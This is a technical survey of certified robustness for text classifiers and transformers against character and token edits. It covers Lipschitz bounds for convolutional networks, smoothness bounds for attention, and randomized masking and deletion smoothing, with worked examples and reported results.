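Each further convolutional layer multiplies this by the sum of its own kernel norms, because the changes at different positions at most add up. Sum pooling has a factor of 1, since the sum of the vectors cannot move further than all of them together. The margin between classes y and z is the product of w_y − w_z with the pooled vector, so the last factor is the size of this weight difference. For one convolutional layer, a substitution therefore changes the margin by at most

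G = M(E) · (‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖) · ‖w_y − w_z‖.

The weight difference has to be measured in the dual of the norm used for the pooled vector. If the pooled vector is measured by the Euclidean norm, so is the weight difference. If one is measured by the maximum norm, the other is measured by the sum of absolute values.

For example, suppose the window is two characters long and vectors are measured in the maximum norm. If M(E) is 1.4, the kernel norms are 0.5 and 0.3, and the weight difference is 2, then G = 1.4 · (0.5 + 0.3) · 2 = 2.24. If the margin is 5, two edits reduce it by at most 4.48, so the prediction cannot change. Three edits could reduce it by up to 6.72, so the certified radius is 2.

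### Insertions and wide windows

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* gives the same G for all three kinds of edit. This value is correct for substitutions at any window width, but it can be too small for insertions and deletions. A substitution changes one slot in each affected window, while an insertion shifts all the characters on one side of it, which can change many slots in the same window.

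Suppose the text is abab… with T letters, and the vectors for a and b are the numbers 1 and −1. A convolutional layer with a window of ten compares the letters in the first and last slots. One ReLU unit is applied to half the first number minus half the last, and a second is applied to the negative of that difference. The margin is the sum of both units' outputs over all windows, so each window inside the text contributes 1 if its end letters differ and 0 if they are equal.

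Letters nine places apart differ in abab…, so all T − 9 windows contribute 1. If one letter is inserted far from both ends, eight windows have end letters on either side of it. Those end letters were eight places apart before the insertion, so they are equal and the windows contribute 0. The new letter is at the end of two other windows, and exactly one of these contributes 1. Nine of the T − 8 windows in the longer text therefore contribute 0, and the total is T − 17. The windows that extend beyond the text contribute the same as before, so the margin falls by 8. But G is 4, since M(E) = 2, the kernel norms are ½ and ½, and the weight difference is 2.

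The error comes from a lemma that bounds the ERP distance between two convolution outputs by the sum of the kernel norms times the ERP distance between the inputs. But the sequences (1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) are at ERP distance 0, because inserting a zero adds nothing to the distance. A layer that subtracts the next number from each number and then applies ReLU has outputs that sum to 1 for the first sequence and 2 for the second. Since the outputs differ while the input distance is 0, this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

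A larger constant repairs the bound. Let R be the number of characters that can influence one position just before pooling. For a single convolutional layer, R is the width of the window. An insertion replaces the R − 1 windows that span the insertion point with R windows that contain the new character. Pair each old window with a new one, which leaves one new window over. Even if every slot differs, each pair changes the margin by at most G, and so does the extra window on its own. (This assumes that a window of zeros gives an output of zero.) An insertion therefore changes the margin by at most R · G, and a deletion, which reverses an insertion, has the same bound. If an attacker makes s substitutions and i insertions or deletions, the total change is at most

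(s + R · i) · G.

The factor R is often larger than necessary. Pairing windows that share as many characters as possible in the same slots reduces R from 10 to 3.5 for a single layer with ten equal kernel norms.

In the example with margin 5, G is also large enough for insertions. Inserting a character between two others replaces one window with two. For each ReLU unit, if both new outputs are positive, their sum exceeds the old output by at most what the new character contributes to the two windows, which is at most 0.8 · 1.4 = 1.12. Otherwise, at most one new output is positive, so their sum is at most 1.12, the maximum for any single output. The sum also can't be more than 1.12 below the old output, because the old output was at most 1.12 and the new ones aren't negative. Multiplying by the weight difference of 2 gives 2.24 again, so the radius of 2 covers all edits.

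### Training with the constant built in

Computing G after ordinary training gives a value too large to be useful. On SST-2, a collection of film review sentences labelled positive or negative, an ordinarily trained network reached 89.0% accuracy, but its G was about 2,850. The margin would have to exceed G to certify a prediction against a single edit, and LipsLev verified no inputs.

Nothing in ordinary training keeps G small relative to the margins. Multiplying all the final weights by 10 makes both the margins and G ten times larger. The larger margins usually reduce the training loss on correctly classified texts, but the certified radii stay the same.

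LipsLev therefore divides each layer by its own constant. It divides the character vectors by M(E), each kernel by the sum of its norms, and the final weights by the largest difference between the weight vectors of two classes. Every factor in G, and therefore G itself, is then at most 1. The network applies these divisions during training, so gradient descent can't increase the margins by making all the weights larger. It has to find weights that separate the classes better. With G = 1, a margin above 1 certifies one substitution and a margin above 2 certifies two.

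On SST-2, the network with this limit had an accuracy of only 62.8%, 26.2 points below the ordinary network. Guessing would score about 50% because the two classes are roughly equal in size, so the limit removed most of what the ordinary network had learned. The interval-trained network of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues lost only 5.6 points on similar sentences, but its training had to protect only against typos involving neighbouring keys, whereas a bound on G restricts the response to every possible substitution.

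After training, LipsLev can increase the certified radius for a given text by leaving out of M(E) every pair of characters in which neither appears in the text. Suppose the vectors for § and ¶ are 0.9 and −0.9, and those of all other characters lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Then M(E) is 1.8 over all pairs, but 1.0 for a text that contains neither symbol. With the kernel norms and weight difference from the example above, G falls from 2.88 to 1.6, which raises the certified radius from 1 to 3 for a margin of 5.

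This bound also holds for several edits, unlike one found by trying single edits of the text, because an optimal sequence of edits changes each original character at most once. For example, if the original text contains neither § nor ¶, there is no need to insert § and then replace it with ¶, because inserting ¶ directly gives the same result.

Bringing the vectors of likely replacements closer together has a similar effect. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used word vectors that place synonyms near each other, and interval bounds could then verify up to 33.2% more examples against synonym substitutions.

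### Results on AG-News

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained three versions of the network on AG-News, each using a different norm to measure vectors. They compared LipsLev with interval bounds and with *brute force*, which runs the network on every text one edit away. They also attacked the networks with a program called Charmer. The table gives the results for one character edit:

| Norm | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Brute force | Interval bounds | LipsLev |
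|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 65.23% | 47.90% | 47.87% | 27.77% | 32.33% |
| Sum of absolute values | 69.63% | 54.47% | 54.43% | 18.93% | 34.50% |
| Euclidean | 74.80% | 62.20% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% |

The Euclidean network has the highest clean and verified accuracy. Its clean accuracy is still well below the 89.5% that Huang, Stanforth and colleagues report for an ordinarily trained character network on the same dataset, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

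Brute force gives the exact share of texts that the network classifies correctly both before and after any one edit, so we can split the 36-point gap between the Euclidean network's clean and verified accuracy into two parts. For 12.7% of the texts, the network is correct at first but some single edit changes its answer, so no proof could certify them. The network classifies another 23.3% correctly under every single edit, but their margins are too small for LipsLev to certify them. The looseness of the bound therefore accounts for almost two thirds of the gap. For the network with the maximum norm, it accounts for slightly less than half (15.5 points, compared with 17.4 from texts whose answer a single edit can change).

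This calculation assumes that every certified text withstands one edit. For networks with wide windows, the proof guarantees this only for substitutions, because LipsLev uses G without the larger factor for insertions and deletions. LipsLev's totals are below those of brute force in every row, so they show no sign of false certificates, but some individual texts could still be falsely certified. Correcting the constant would make the guarantee sounder and lower the verified accuracies.

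For a single edit of any kind, interval bounds verified fewer texts than LipsLev and took slightly longer than brute force, which is exact, so they had no advantage. They are more useful when a text may contain many edits but the list of possible single edits is short, as with keyboard errors.

At two edits, LipsLev was the only method that could verify any texts. The interval method did not apply, and brute force ran out of time, since a text with 33,000 neighbours at one edit has roughly half a billion at two. LipsLev needs no extra computation because it compares the margin with 2G instead of G. Its verified accuracy was 11.60% with the maximum norm, 12.53% with the sum of absolute values and 13.93% with the Euclidean norm.

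Without brute force, the attack is the only way to estimate how much of this drop is due to fragility. For the Euclidean network, Charmer reduced the accuracy to 46.47%, so at least 28.3% of the texts are classified correctly at first but can be misclassified after two edits. Another 32.5% withstood the attack but were not certified. At one edit, Charmer came within 0.2 points of the exact figure for all three networks. If it is nearly as effective at two edits, most of these uncertified texts are robust and the bound is too loose to certify them.

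LipsLev's main advantage is speed. For the Euclidean network at one edit, it took 0.0097 seconds, compared with 29.12 seconds for brute force and 31.54 for interval bounds, making it about 3,000 times faster. With the other two norms, it took about 0.0015 seconds and was more than 10,000 times faster, in line with the four orders of magnitude mentioned in the paper's abstract.

### Longer texts

The length of a text affects its margin, although it doesn't appear in G. Because sum pooling adds the evidence from all positions, a text with twice as much evidence for its topic can have about twice the margin. If we repeat the text with margin 5 from the earlier example, the new margin is about 10, apart from the effect of the windows where the two copies meet. With G = 2.24, the certified radius rises from 2 to 4. A short text can have too small a margin to certify even one edit with the same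 G.

A longer text doesn't always have a larger margin. If its second half is about a different topic, the contributions of the two halves may cancel out. A longer text also gives an attacker more possible edits, but this only increases the computation needed for brute force. LipsLev bounds the effect of the worst edit without listing the edits, so its certificate doesn't have to be adjusted for how many there are.

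### Larger models

Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles to extending the method to current models. The first is the tokenizer, whose Lipschitz constant would multiply G. Reading characters directly avoids this factor, but transformers perform worse with characters than with sub-word tokens, which is the second obstacle. The third is attention, because the bound for convolution relies on fixed windows, while attention lets a token influence every other position with a strength that depends on the text.

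*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer much as LipsLev analyses convolution. It considers attacks that keep the characters of a text but split them into different tokens, and measures the change by the edit distance between the two token sequences. It follows the effect of up to k token changes from the embedding to the output, which gives a bound for comparing how robust different models are.

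Luo and colleagues review LipsLev under the heading of large language models, but the published results for LipsLev are for small convolutional classifiers. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still called it a first step.

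## How much can one token change a transformer's output?

Transformers combine the positions of a text by *attention*, which needs a different analysis from convolution because its weights depend on the text. Let x₁, …, x_n be the vectors of a text with n tokens. An attention layer computes a score for every pair of positions,

s_ij = x_i · (A x_j),

where A is a learned matrix, and turns the scores of position i into weights:

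p_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_in)).

The output at position i is the weighted average p_i1 · V x₁ + … + p_in · V x_n, where V is another learned matrix. The weights are positive and add up to 1. If one token's score is 2 higher than another's, its weight is e² ≈ 7.4 times as large. In language models that read from left to right, attention is *masked*, meaning position i averages only over positions 1 to i. A transformer alternates attention layers with small networks that process each position separately, and adds each layer's input to that layer's output.

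### Why there is no constant for arbitrary vectors

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be any real vectors. The proof is easiest to follow when each vector is a single number and A and V are both 1. Take the three inputs 0, t and −t. At the first position all scores are 0, so the output is the plain average, which is 0. If the first input rises slightly above 0, weight moves from −t to t, and the further apart these two are, the faster the output moves. Its rate of change is the variance of the inputs plus 1/3:

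2t²/3 + 1/3.

This is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, so no single constant works for every t.

Kim and colleagues also propose a version of attention that has a finite Lipschitz constant. It computes scores from the distance between two transformed vectors instead of their dot product, and uses the same matrix to transform both. For texts of n tokens, its Euclidean constant grows at most like √n · log n, however large the vectors are.

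A text model, however, has only finitely many possible input vectors, because a finite vocabulary has finitely many token vectors and texts of bounded length have finitely many positions. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) therefore does not regard the restriction to bounded inputs as a significant limitation in practice. *Layer normalisation* keeps the vectors bounded in later layers by rescaling the vector at each position to a standard size before or after each layer. So a constant exists at any given length, as it does for every function on texts of that length, and the question is how large it is.

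### Bounds for vectors of limited size

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, bound the constant for n vectors of length at most R. Distances are Euclidean and cover all positions together, as for concatenated token vectors. They prove that the constant is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4n + 1) + n),

where ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ are the largest factors by which the matrices stretch a vector. For masked attention, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1. If ‖A‖, ‖V‖ and R are all 1 and the text has 100 tokens, the bound is 38.8 without masking and 24.6 with it. If R is 10 instead, the first figure rises to about 3,470.

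The bound grows like √n because many positions can depend on the same token. Suppose all n positions give almost all their weight to one token. If that token's vector moves by a small distance h, each of the n outputs moves by about h, so the whole output moves by about √n · h in Euclidean distance. Castin and colleagues prove that no better rate is possible unless n is enormous. When V is the identity, the Lipschitz constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 for all lengths up to 1 + e^(2γR²), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. In trained BERT and GPT-2, γR² is between about 100 and 1,000, so every real text is short enough for this lower bound to apply.

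They also give a bound that does not depend on n at all:

‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · e^(2‖A‖R²).

When all three quantities equal 1, this bound is 29.6, which is below the first bound for texts of 59 tokens or more. But if ‖A‖R² is 100, the bound is about 2 × 10⁸⁹.

On real text, the constant can grow more slowly. Castin and colleagues measured how strongly attention layers react to very small changes in the input vectors, using passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and AG-News. In BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, this local constant grew roughly like the fourth root of n, compared with √n for vectors constructed to make it as large as possible. In the trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had larger vectors.

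Replacing a token is a large change to the input, though, which limits what such bounds can certify. Each output of an attention layer is an average of vectors of length at most ‖V‖R, so one output can move by at most 2‖V‖R, and n outputs together by at most 2‖V‖R · √n. In the example with 100 tokens, this limit is 20. Replacing a token with one that has the opposite vector moves the input by 2, and the first bound then allows the output to move by 77.6. The bound is below the limit only if the old and new token vectors are less than about 0.52 apart. With ‖A‖R² = 100, they would have to be less than 0.006R apart.

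Luo and colleagues compare several bounds of this kind. The bound by Hu and colleagues (2024) grows with the square of the sequence length. The one by Yudin and colleagues (2025) uses the attention weights of the given text and includes a factor that measures how quickly those weights can shift. This factor is 0 if a position gives all its weight to one token and 1/n if it spreads its weight evenly over all n tokens. Attention is most sensitive when a position divides its weight equally between two tokens, where the factor reaches its maximum of 1/2. But the weights change when a token does, so a certificate would need the bound at every point between the token's old vector and its new one.

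The constants also multiply from layer to layer. Because a transformer adds each layer's input to its output, an attention layer with constant 38.8 contributes a factor of 39.8. Twelve such layers give a product of about 10¹⁹, even if the rest of the model contributes only a factor of 1.

One can instead limit the constant during training, as LipsLev does for convolutional networks. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) did this with transformers of up to 145 million parameters. With a bound below 10, the largest model reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Its bound had to rise to 10²⁶⁴ for it to match the ordinary model. The true constant may be far smaller, but a bound of this size can't certify any prediction. A model with two million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text, which is far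 easier to predict.

### The 1/n lemma

The bounds above add up the changes at all positions. But a classifier or language model usually computes its answer from a single position, often the last, where one token among many may have very little effect. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) proves that if a transformer's parameters stay fixed while texts get longer, replacing one of n tokens changes the vector at any other position by at most c/n, where c depends on the parameters but not on n.

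The proof starts from the fact that no token can get much weight. The vectors are bounded, so all scores lie between −S and S for some S. Each exponential is then between e^(−S) and e^S, and no weight is larger than e^(2S)/n. Now replace token i and look at the first attention layer at some other position. Removing the old token moves the average by at most its weight times the distance between its vector and the average of the rest. Adding the new token has an effect of at most the same size. If the vectors being averaged have length at most R, each distance is at most 2R, so the total change is at most

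4R · e^(2S)/n.

After this layer, the vector at position i may have changed a lot, while those at the other n − 1 positions have changed by order 1/n. In the next layer, position i again has a weight of at most e^(2S)/n, so its large change shifts the weighted averages at the other positions by only order 1/n. The other vectors and their scores have also changed by order 1/n, which shifts these averages by order 1/n as well. The same argument applies to every later layer, though c grows each time.

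*On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) gives a related bound for a single attention layer that also covers texts of different lengths. It treats the token vectors as a cloud of equally weighted points and measures the distance between two clouds as the smallest average distance the points must move to turn one into the other. Replacing one of n vectors moves the cloud by at most the distance between the old and new vectors divided by n. Inserting a vector moves it by at most the diameter of the space divided by n + 1, so the effect is also of order 1/n. This holds only if the other vectors stay the same. If the vectors include absolute positions, inserting a token at the start changes all of them.

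### Parity

PARITY is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the correct answer. Suppose a transformer solves the task by giving odd strings a positive score and even strings a negative one. Flipping any bit except the last must then change the score's sign, but it can change the score by at most c/n, so every score is within c/n of zero. As strings get longer, the model's probability for the correct answer approaches 50%, and its cross-entropy approaches 1 bit, the same as for random guessing.

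The answers can still be correct under this lemma, because even a score of 0.0001 is positive. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, construct a transformer that solves PARITY perfectly for strings of any length. It averages over all positions to compute the share of 1s, uses this share to find the position whose number equals the count of 1s, and reads from the position vector whether that number is odd or even.

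Chiang and Cholak also show that layer normalisation can bring the model's cross-entropy arbitrarily close to 0. The proof of the lemma requires the steps at each position to be Lipschitz, and layer normalisation is not. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which turns both (0.1, −0.1) and (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1). A difference of order 1/n can therefore become a difference of fixed size. Castin and colleagues rely on normalisation to bound the inputs to attention, but it can also enlarge small changes without limit. In practice, programs add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With the common value of 0.00001, (0.001, −0.001) becomes only about (0.3, −0.3), and no difference can grow by a factor of more than about 316.

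Their third method is to multiply all attention scores by log n. This helps with tasks that depend on one particular token, such as deciding whether a string begins with a 1. Suppose the first token has a score of 2 and all others have a score of 0. In a text of 1,000 tokens, its weight is normally e²/(e² + 999), or 0.7%. Multiplying the scores by log n changes e² to n², which raises the weight to 99.9%. The lemma no longer applies because the largest score S now grows with the length of the text.

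The existence of such a transformer doesn't mean that training will find it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that transformers whose output depends on many individual positions occupy isolated points in the space of parameters. A small change to the parameters destroys the function. To turn a difference of order 1/n into a clear answer, the network has to magnify it about n times, and it then magnifies small errors in its own weights as well. Training therefore favours functions that react less to single tokens, and models that learn PARITY on short strings tend to fail on longer ones. (Whether a task needs such sensitivity at all is a separate matter.)

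### Why a change of order 1/n can still flip an answer

The constant c can be very large. With S = 1 and R = 1, the bound for one layer is 29.6/n, or about 0.03 for a text of 1,000 tokens. With S = 5, it is about 88,000/n. Since the average can never move by more than 2, this bound is informative only for texts of more than 44,000 tokens. Given the values that Castin and colleagues found in BERT and GPT-2, S would have to be at least about 100 to cover all vectors of the size that occurs in those models, and the bound would then be informative only for texts of more than 10⁸⁷ tokens. For trained models, the lemma describes what happens as the text length goes to infinity, but its bound is not useful at the lengths people use.

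In such a model, attention can concentrate on one token even in a long text. If one token's score is 12 higher than all the others, that token gets 99% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, because e¹² is about 163,000. Replacing it can change the output completely. Its weight gets close to zero only when the text has far more than 163,000 tokens.

Even a small change in the output can change the prediction if the margin is small. In the example with S = 1, a bound of 0.03 does not rule this out for a prediction with a margin of 0.02. The lemma also does not cover the output at the replaced token's own position. A language model predicts the next token from the last position, so replacing the last token of a prompt can have a large effect however long the prompt is.

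A model may also react too little. *On the Regularity of Attention* discusses an earlier finding that a language model completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". It hypothesizes that attention may be too smooth to separate the two sentences. The 1/n rate can hardly be the whole explanation, since the sentences have fewer than ten words.

### Continuity and isolation

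If replacing one token changes the output by at most c/n, then by the one-edit rule, replacing k tokens changes it by at most c · k/n, as long as the last token stays the same. The output is therefore Lipschitz in the relative Hamming distance, with the same constant c at every length. However, the proof above assumes that every position averages over all n tokens. With masking, early positions average over only a few tokens, so a change near the start of a text affects those positions much more.

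A small example shows the difference. Take two masked attention layers that give equal weight to all visible tokens, and let each token be 0 or 1. The first layer computes the average of the tokens up to each position, and the second averages these averages. If the first k of n tokens change from 0 to 1, the output at the last position rises by nearly

r · (1 + log(1/r)), with r = k/n,

and this is also an upper bound for any other k tokens. Changing the first 1% of a long text moves the output by about 0.056, and changing the first 0.01% moves it by about 0.001. The ratio of output change to r is 5.6 in the first case and 10.2 in the second, and it grows without limit as r shrinks. So no Lipschitz constant in r works for all lengths. But the function satisfies the Hölder condition in r for every exponent below 1. For exponent 1/2, a constant of 1.22 is enough.

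The continuity theorem of Pasten and colleagues also uses the relative Hamming distance and requires the last token to stay the same, but it does cover transformers with masking. It gives no rate, so it is compatible with examples like this one.

Pasten and colleagues derive a second property from it, which they call *isolation*. A model that has learned to continue one infinite sequence cannot also learn certain others that are too close to it. For example, one sequence might be all 0s, and another might have 1s at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0s elsewhere. Their first 1,023 tokens differ in nine positions, or 0.9%, and both texts end in 0, but the next token is 0 in the first sequence and 1 in the second. For the tokens before the 20th power of two, the difference is only 0.002%. By continuity, the model's predictions for the two texts become more alike as this difference shrinks,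 so it can't keep predicting 0 after one and 1 after the other with a fixed degree of confidence.

If the model has learned the sequence of 0s, it will therefore also predict 0 where the second sequence continues with a 1. Pasten and colleagues describe this as a basin of attraction around the learned sequence. In their experiments, both effects also appeared in transformers of practical size. The theorem still allows different predictions for two similar texts if their last tokens differ, or if the texts are short enough for a few changed tokens to be a substantial share.

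### Measuring the response of next-token distributions

Because the proven bounds are so loose, researchers also measure how much a language model's predictions change when its prompt is edited. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines a measure for whole responses. The model first writes a response to the original prompt. One then appends this response, token by token, to both the original and the edited prompt, and compares the two next-token distributions at each step. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these distributions, averaged over all steps, and ranges from 0 to 1. Both prompts get the same response because two responses that differ in one early word may continue quite differently, which would hide the direct effect of the edit.

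Maloyan describes the largest value of this measure over all prompts one edit apart as the discrete counterpart of a Lipschitz constant. But the one-edit rule does not hold for this measure, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only options, one edit raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 70%. The edits cause divergences of about 0.007 and 0.008, but the divergence between the first and last distributions is 0.030, twice their sum. The square root of the divergence is a metric, so if one compares all prompts along the same response and no single edit causes a divergence of more than D, k edits can cause at most k² · D. The ordinary bound of k times the one-edit value holds for total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

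A prompt of 100 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000 has about ten million neighbours one edit away, so researchers test only a sample of edits. The largest ratio they observe is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because an untested pair may have a larger ratio. Maloyan makes this point about systems that look up documents before answering, and adds that the 99th percentile, often used to exclude outliers, does not even bound the ratios already observed.

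Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, propose a method that explores several continuations of a text when the model is uncertain about the next token. To justify it, they assume that if two candidate tokens lead to similar next-token distributions, the best continuations after them have similar log-likelihoods. This is a Lipschitz condition whose input is a distribution. They tested it on 100 prompts from mathematics, programming and science by adding small random noise to the token vectors. For each prompt, they computed the ratio of the change in a continuation's log-likelihood to the total variation distance between the next-token distributions with and without the noise.

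A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of about 0.04, and 95% of the individual ratios were below about 1.5. Evans and colleagues conclude that the assumption is realistic. However, the slope describes typical behaviour, and any valid constant for these data must be larger than about 1.5 to cover the remaining 5% of ratios. The experiment also provides little evidence about edits to the text. The noise moves each token vector slightly, usually to a point that corresponds to no token, whereas the assumption concerns two different tokens, whose vectors may be far apart. And because both quantities are outputs of the model, their ratio can be small even if a single edit changes both a great deal.

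## How does random deletion or masking give a guarantee for any classifier?

*Randomized smoothing* makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs a classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. If two texts differ by only a few edits, many of their altered copies can be identical, and any classifier gives the same answer for identical copies. The guarantee therefore depends only on how smoothing alters the text, so the classifier can be a transformer of any size or a model available only through queries over the internet. Smoothing needs no layer-by-layer analysis of the network, which for transformers gives bounds too loose to certify the predictions of trained models.

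Let h be the original classifier, called the base classifier, and let φ(x) be a random copy of the text x. The smoothed score of class y is

p_y(x) = the probability that h(φ(x)) = y.

We can generate the random copies of two texts x and x′ with shared random choices. If the copies are identical with probability at least 1 − δ, then h gives them different answers with probability at most δ, so p_y(x) and p_y(x′) differ by at most δ. The same bound holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1. If δ depends only on the number of edits r, it bounds the modulus of continuity ω(r) of every smoothed score, however erratic h is.

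### Masking

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, developed this idea for attacks that change a few pixels of an image. Their method keeps k randomly chosen pixels and hides the rest. RanMASK, introduced by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, does the same with words, replacing the hidden ones with a mask symbol.

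Suppose two texts of n tokens differ at r positions, and the program keeps the same k positions in both. The masked copies are identical unless one of the kept positions is among the r changed ones. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k positions out of n, and C(n − r, k) of them avoid all the changes. So

|p_y(x) − p_y(x′)| ≤ 1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k).

For r = 1 this is k/n, the chance of keeping the one changed token. With n = 100 and k = 10, the bound is 0.10 for one change, 0.19 for two and 0.42 for five. If p_y(x) is 0.95, it is still at least 0.53 after five changes. Since this is more than half, y is still the most likely class and the prediction does not change.

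On MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi reached about 97% accuracy by keeping 45 pixels, and they certified more than half of the images against any change of 8 pixels. With only 5 pixels, the accuracy was about 32%.

Earlier certificates for word substitutions required the defender to know which synonyms an attacker might use. RanMASK's certificates hold for any replacement word. Zeng and colleagues used it to certify more than half of the AG-News texts against any change of five words, and more than half of the SST-2 texts against any change of two.

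Some published radii for masking are larger than the bound supports. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK's accuracy on AG-News fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words masked to 91.1% with 90% masked, while the median certified number of changes rose from 1 to 5. But with only 40% masked, a changed word is visible in 60% of the copies. In the worst case the classifier's answer changes on all of these, so no certificate is possible for even one change. *MaskPure* also follows Zeng and colleagues in multiplying the bound by β, the probability that the classifier gives the original answer on copies of the original text that include a position the attacker will change. It estimates β by the overall score p_y(x). The true β can be higher for the words an attacker selects, so the radius is not strictly proved.

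The proof for masking fails when a word is inserted. Adding a word at the front of a text moves every later word to a new position, so the masked copies no longer match.

### Deletion

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes tokens instead of masking them. It removes each token independently with probability p and joins the remaining tokens. Because this leaves no gaps, deletion can remove all evidence that a word was inserted. If *RS-Del* deletes "not" from "the film is not good", it gets a text that it could also have obtained from "the film is good".

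To prove a bound, take two texts x and x′ that are r edits apart. The tokens that no edit touches occur in both texts in the same order. Each text has at most r further tokens, because a substitution accounts for one in each text, and an insertion or deletion for one in only one of them. Now make the same random choice for each shared token in both texts, and pair up the further tokens so that each pair also shares a choice. With probability at least p^r, the program deletes all the further tokens. The two copies then consist of the same selection of shared tokens, so they are identical. Therefore

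|p_y(x) − p_y(x′)| ≤ 1 − p^r.

Random deletion alone thus gives a guarantee against insertions, deletions and substitutions. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the text and is nearly the same as the one for masking. Deleting 90% of the tokens gives a bound of 0.41 for five edits, compared with 0.42 for masking 90 of 100 tokens.

No smaller bound holds for every base classifier. Suppose h outputs "yes" exactly when a text contains the word "zeppelin". For a text with r copies of the word, the smoothed score for "yes" is 1 − p^r, the probability that at least one copy remains. Replacing all r copies with other words reduces the score to 0.

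In *RS-Del*, the bound appears as a lower limit: a class with score μ keeps a score of at least μ − 1 + p^r after r edits. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, add an upper limit for the other classes, so that the certificate can use the score μ′ of the runner-up. The margin μ − μ′ falls by at most 2(1 − p^r), because one class may lose 1 − p^r while another gains as much. The prediction stands if

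p^r > 1 − (μ − μ′)/2.

If the leading class has a score of 0.45 and every other class has at most 0.10, the leading class has no majority, but this condition still certifies one edit when p = 0.9.

Both papers also give larger radii for attackers who can use only some kinds of edit. Suppose x′ has a tokens that are not shared with x, and x has b tokens that are not shared with x′. Then

p_y(x′) ≥ p^(a − b) · (p_y(x) − 1 + p^b).

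With a = b = r, this is the lower bound for r substitutions. With p = 0.9, μ = 0.95 and μ′ = 0.05, the certified radius is 5 if all types of edit are allowed, 6 if tokens can only be added, and 21 if tokens can only be deleted.

### What a curved bound adds

The function 1 − p^r is concave, so each edit raises it by less than the one before. With p = 0.9, the first edit can change the score by 0.1, the second by a further 0.09 and the third by 0.081. A random copy with one changed token may already be misclassified, in which case a second changed token cannot make that copy's result any worse.

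A Lipschitz constant can't express this. The largest effect of one edit is 0.1, and the one-edit rule turns this into a bound of 0.1 · r. The following table shows both bounds for a score of 0.95, which has to stay above 0.5:

| Edits | Lowest score with 0.1 per edit | Lowest score with 1 − 0.9^r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
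| 6 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The Lipschitz constant certifies four edits and the full modulus five. At a deletion rate of 99%, they certify 44 and 59. The full modulus has the greatest advantage when the score is close to 1, where the condition becomes p^r > 1/2. For high deletion rates, this allows about 0.69/(1 − p) edits, compared with 0.5/(1 − p) for the Lipschitz bound, a gain of at most about 39%. If the score is only slightly above 0.5, both bounds allow few edits and nearly agree, because the modulus is almost linear over that range.

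### Estimating the scores by sampling

Computing p_y(x) exactly requires running the classifier on every possible copy. This is feasible for a text of ten words, which has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deletion patterns, and the resulting certificate is certain. The number of patterns doubles with each additional word, so for longer texts the program draws a random sample of copies.

*RS-Del* uses two independent samples. The program takes the most frequent answer in the first sample as its prediction. It uses the second to compute a lower confidence bound on that answer's score, which is a number that exceeds the true score with probability at most α, often 5%. Using the same sample for both steps would tend to overestimate the score, because an answer can be the most frequent in a sample partly by chance. If the lower bound is below one half, the program *abstains*, or gives no answer.

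More copies give a tighter confidence bound. The table assumes that 95% of the copies receive the same answer and that the program deletes 90% of the tokens:

| Copies | Copies with the leading answer | Lower bound on the score (95% confidence) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 0.784 | 3 |
| 100 | 95 | 0.898 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 3,800 | 0.944 | 5 |

When all 4,000 copies receive the same answer, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% reduces the lower bound only from 0.9993 to 0.9983.

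The certificate applies to the ideal classifier that averages over all possible copies. Levine and Feizi point out that a program that estimates this average can still err on the edited text, so its errors need a separate bound. In the example with p = 0.9, five edits may reduce a score of 0.95 to 0.54. With two classes, a majority vote among 1,000 copies would then be wrong about 0.5% of the time, and a vote among 100 copies about 20% of the time. The program can reduce this risk by drawing more copies or abstaining when the vote is close.

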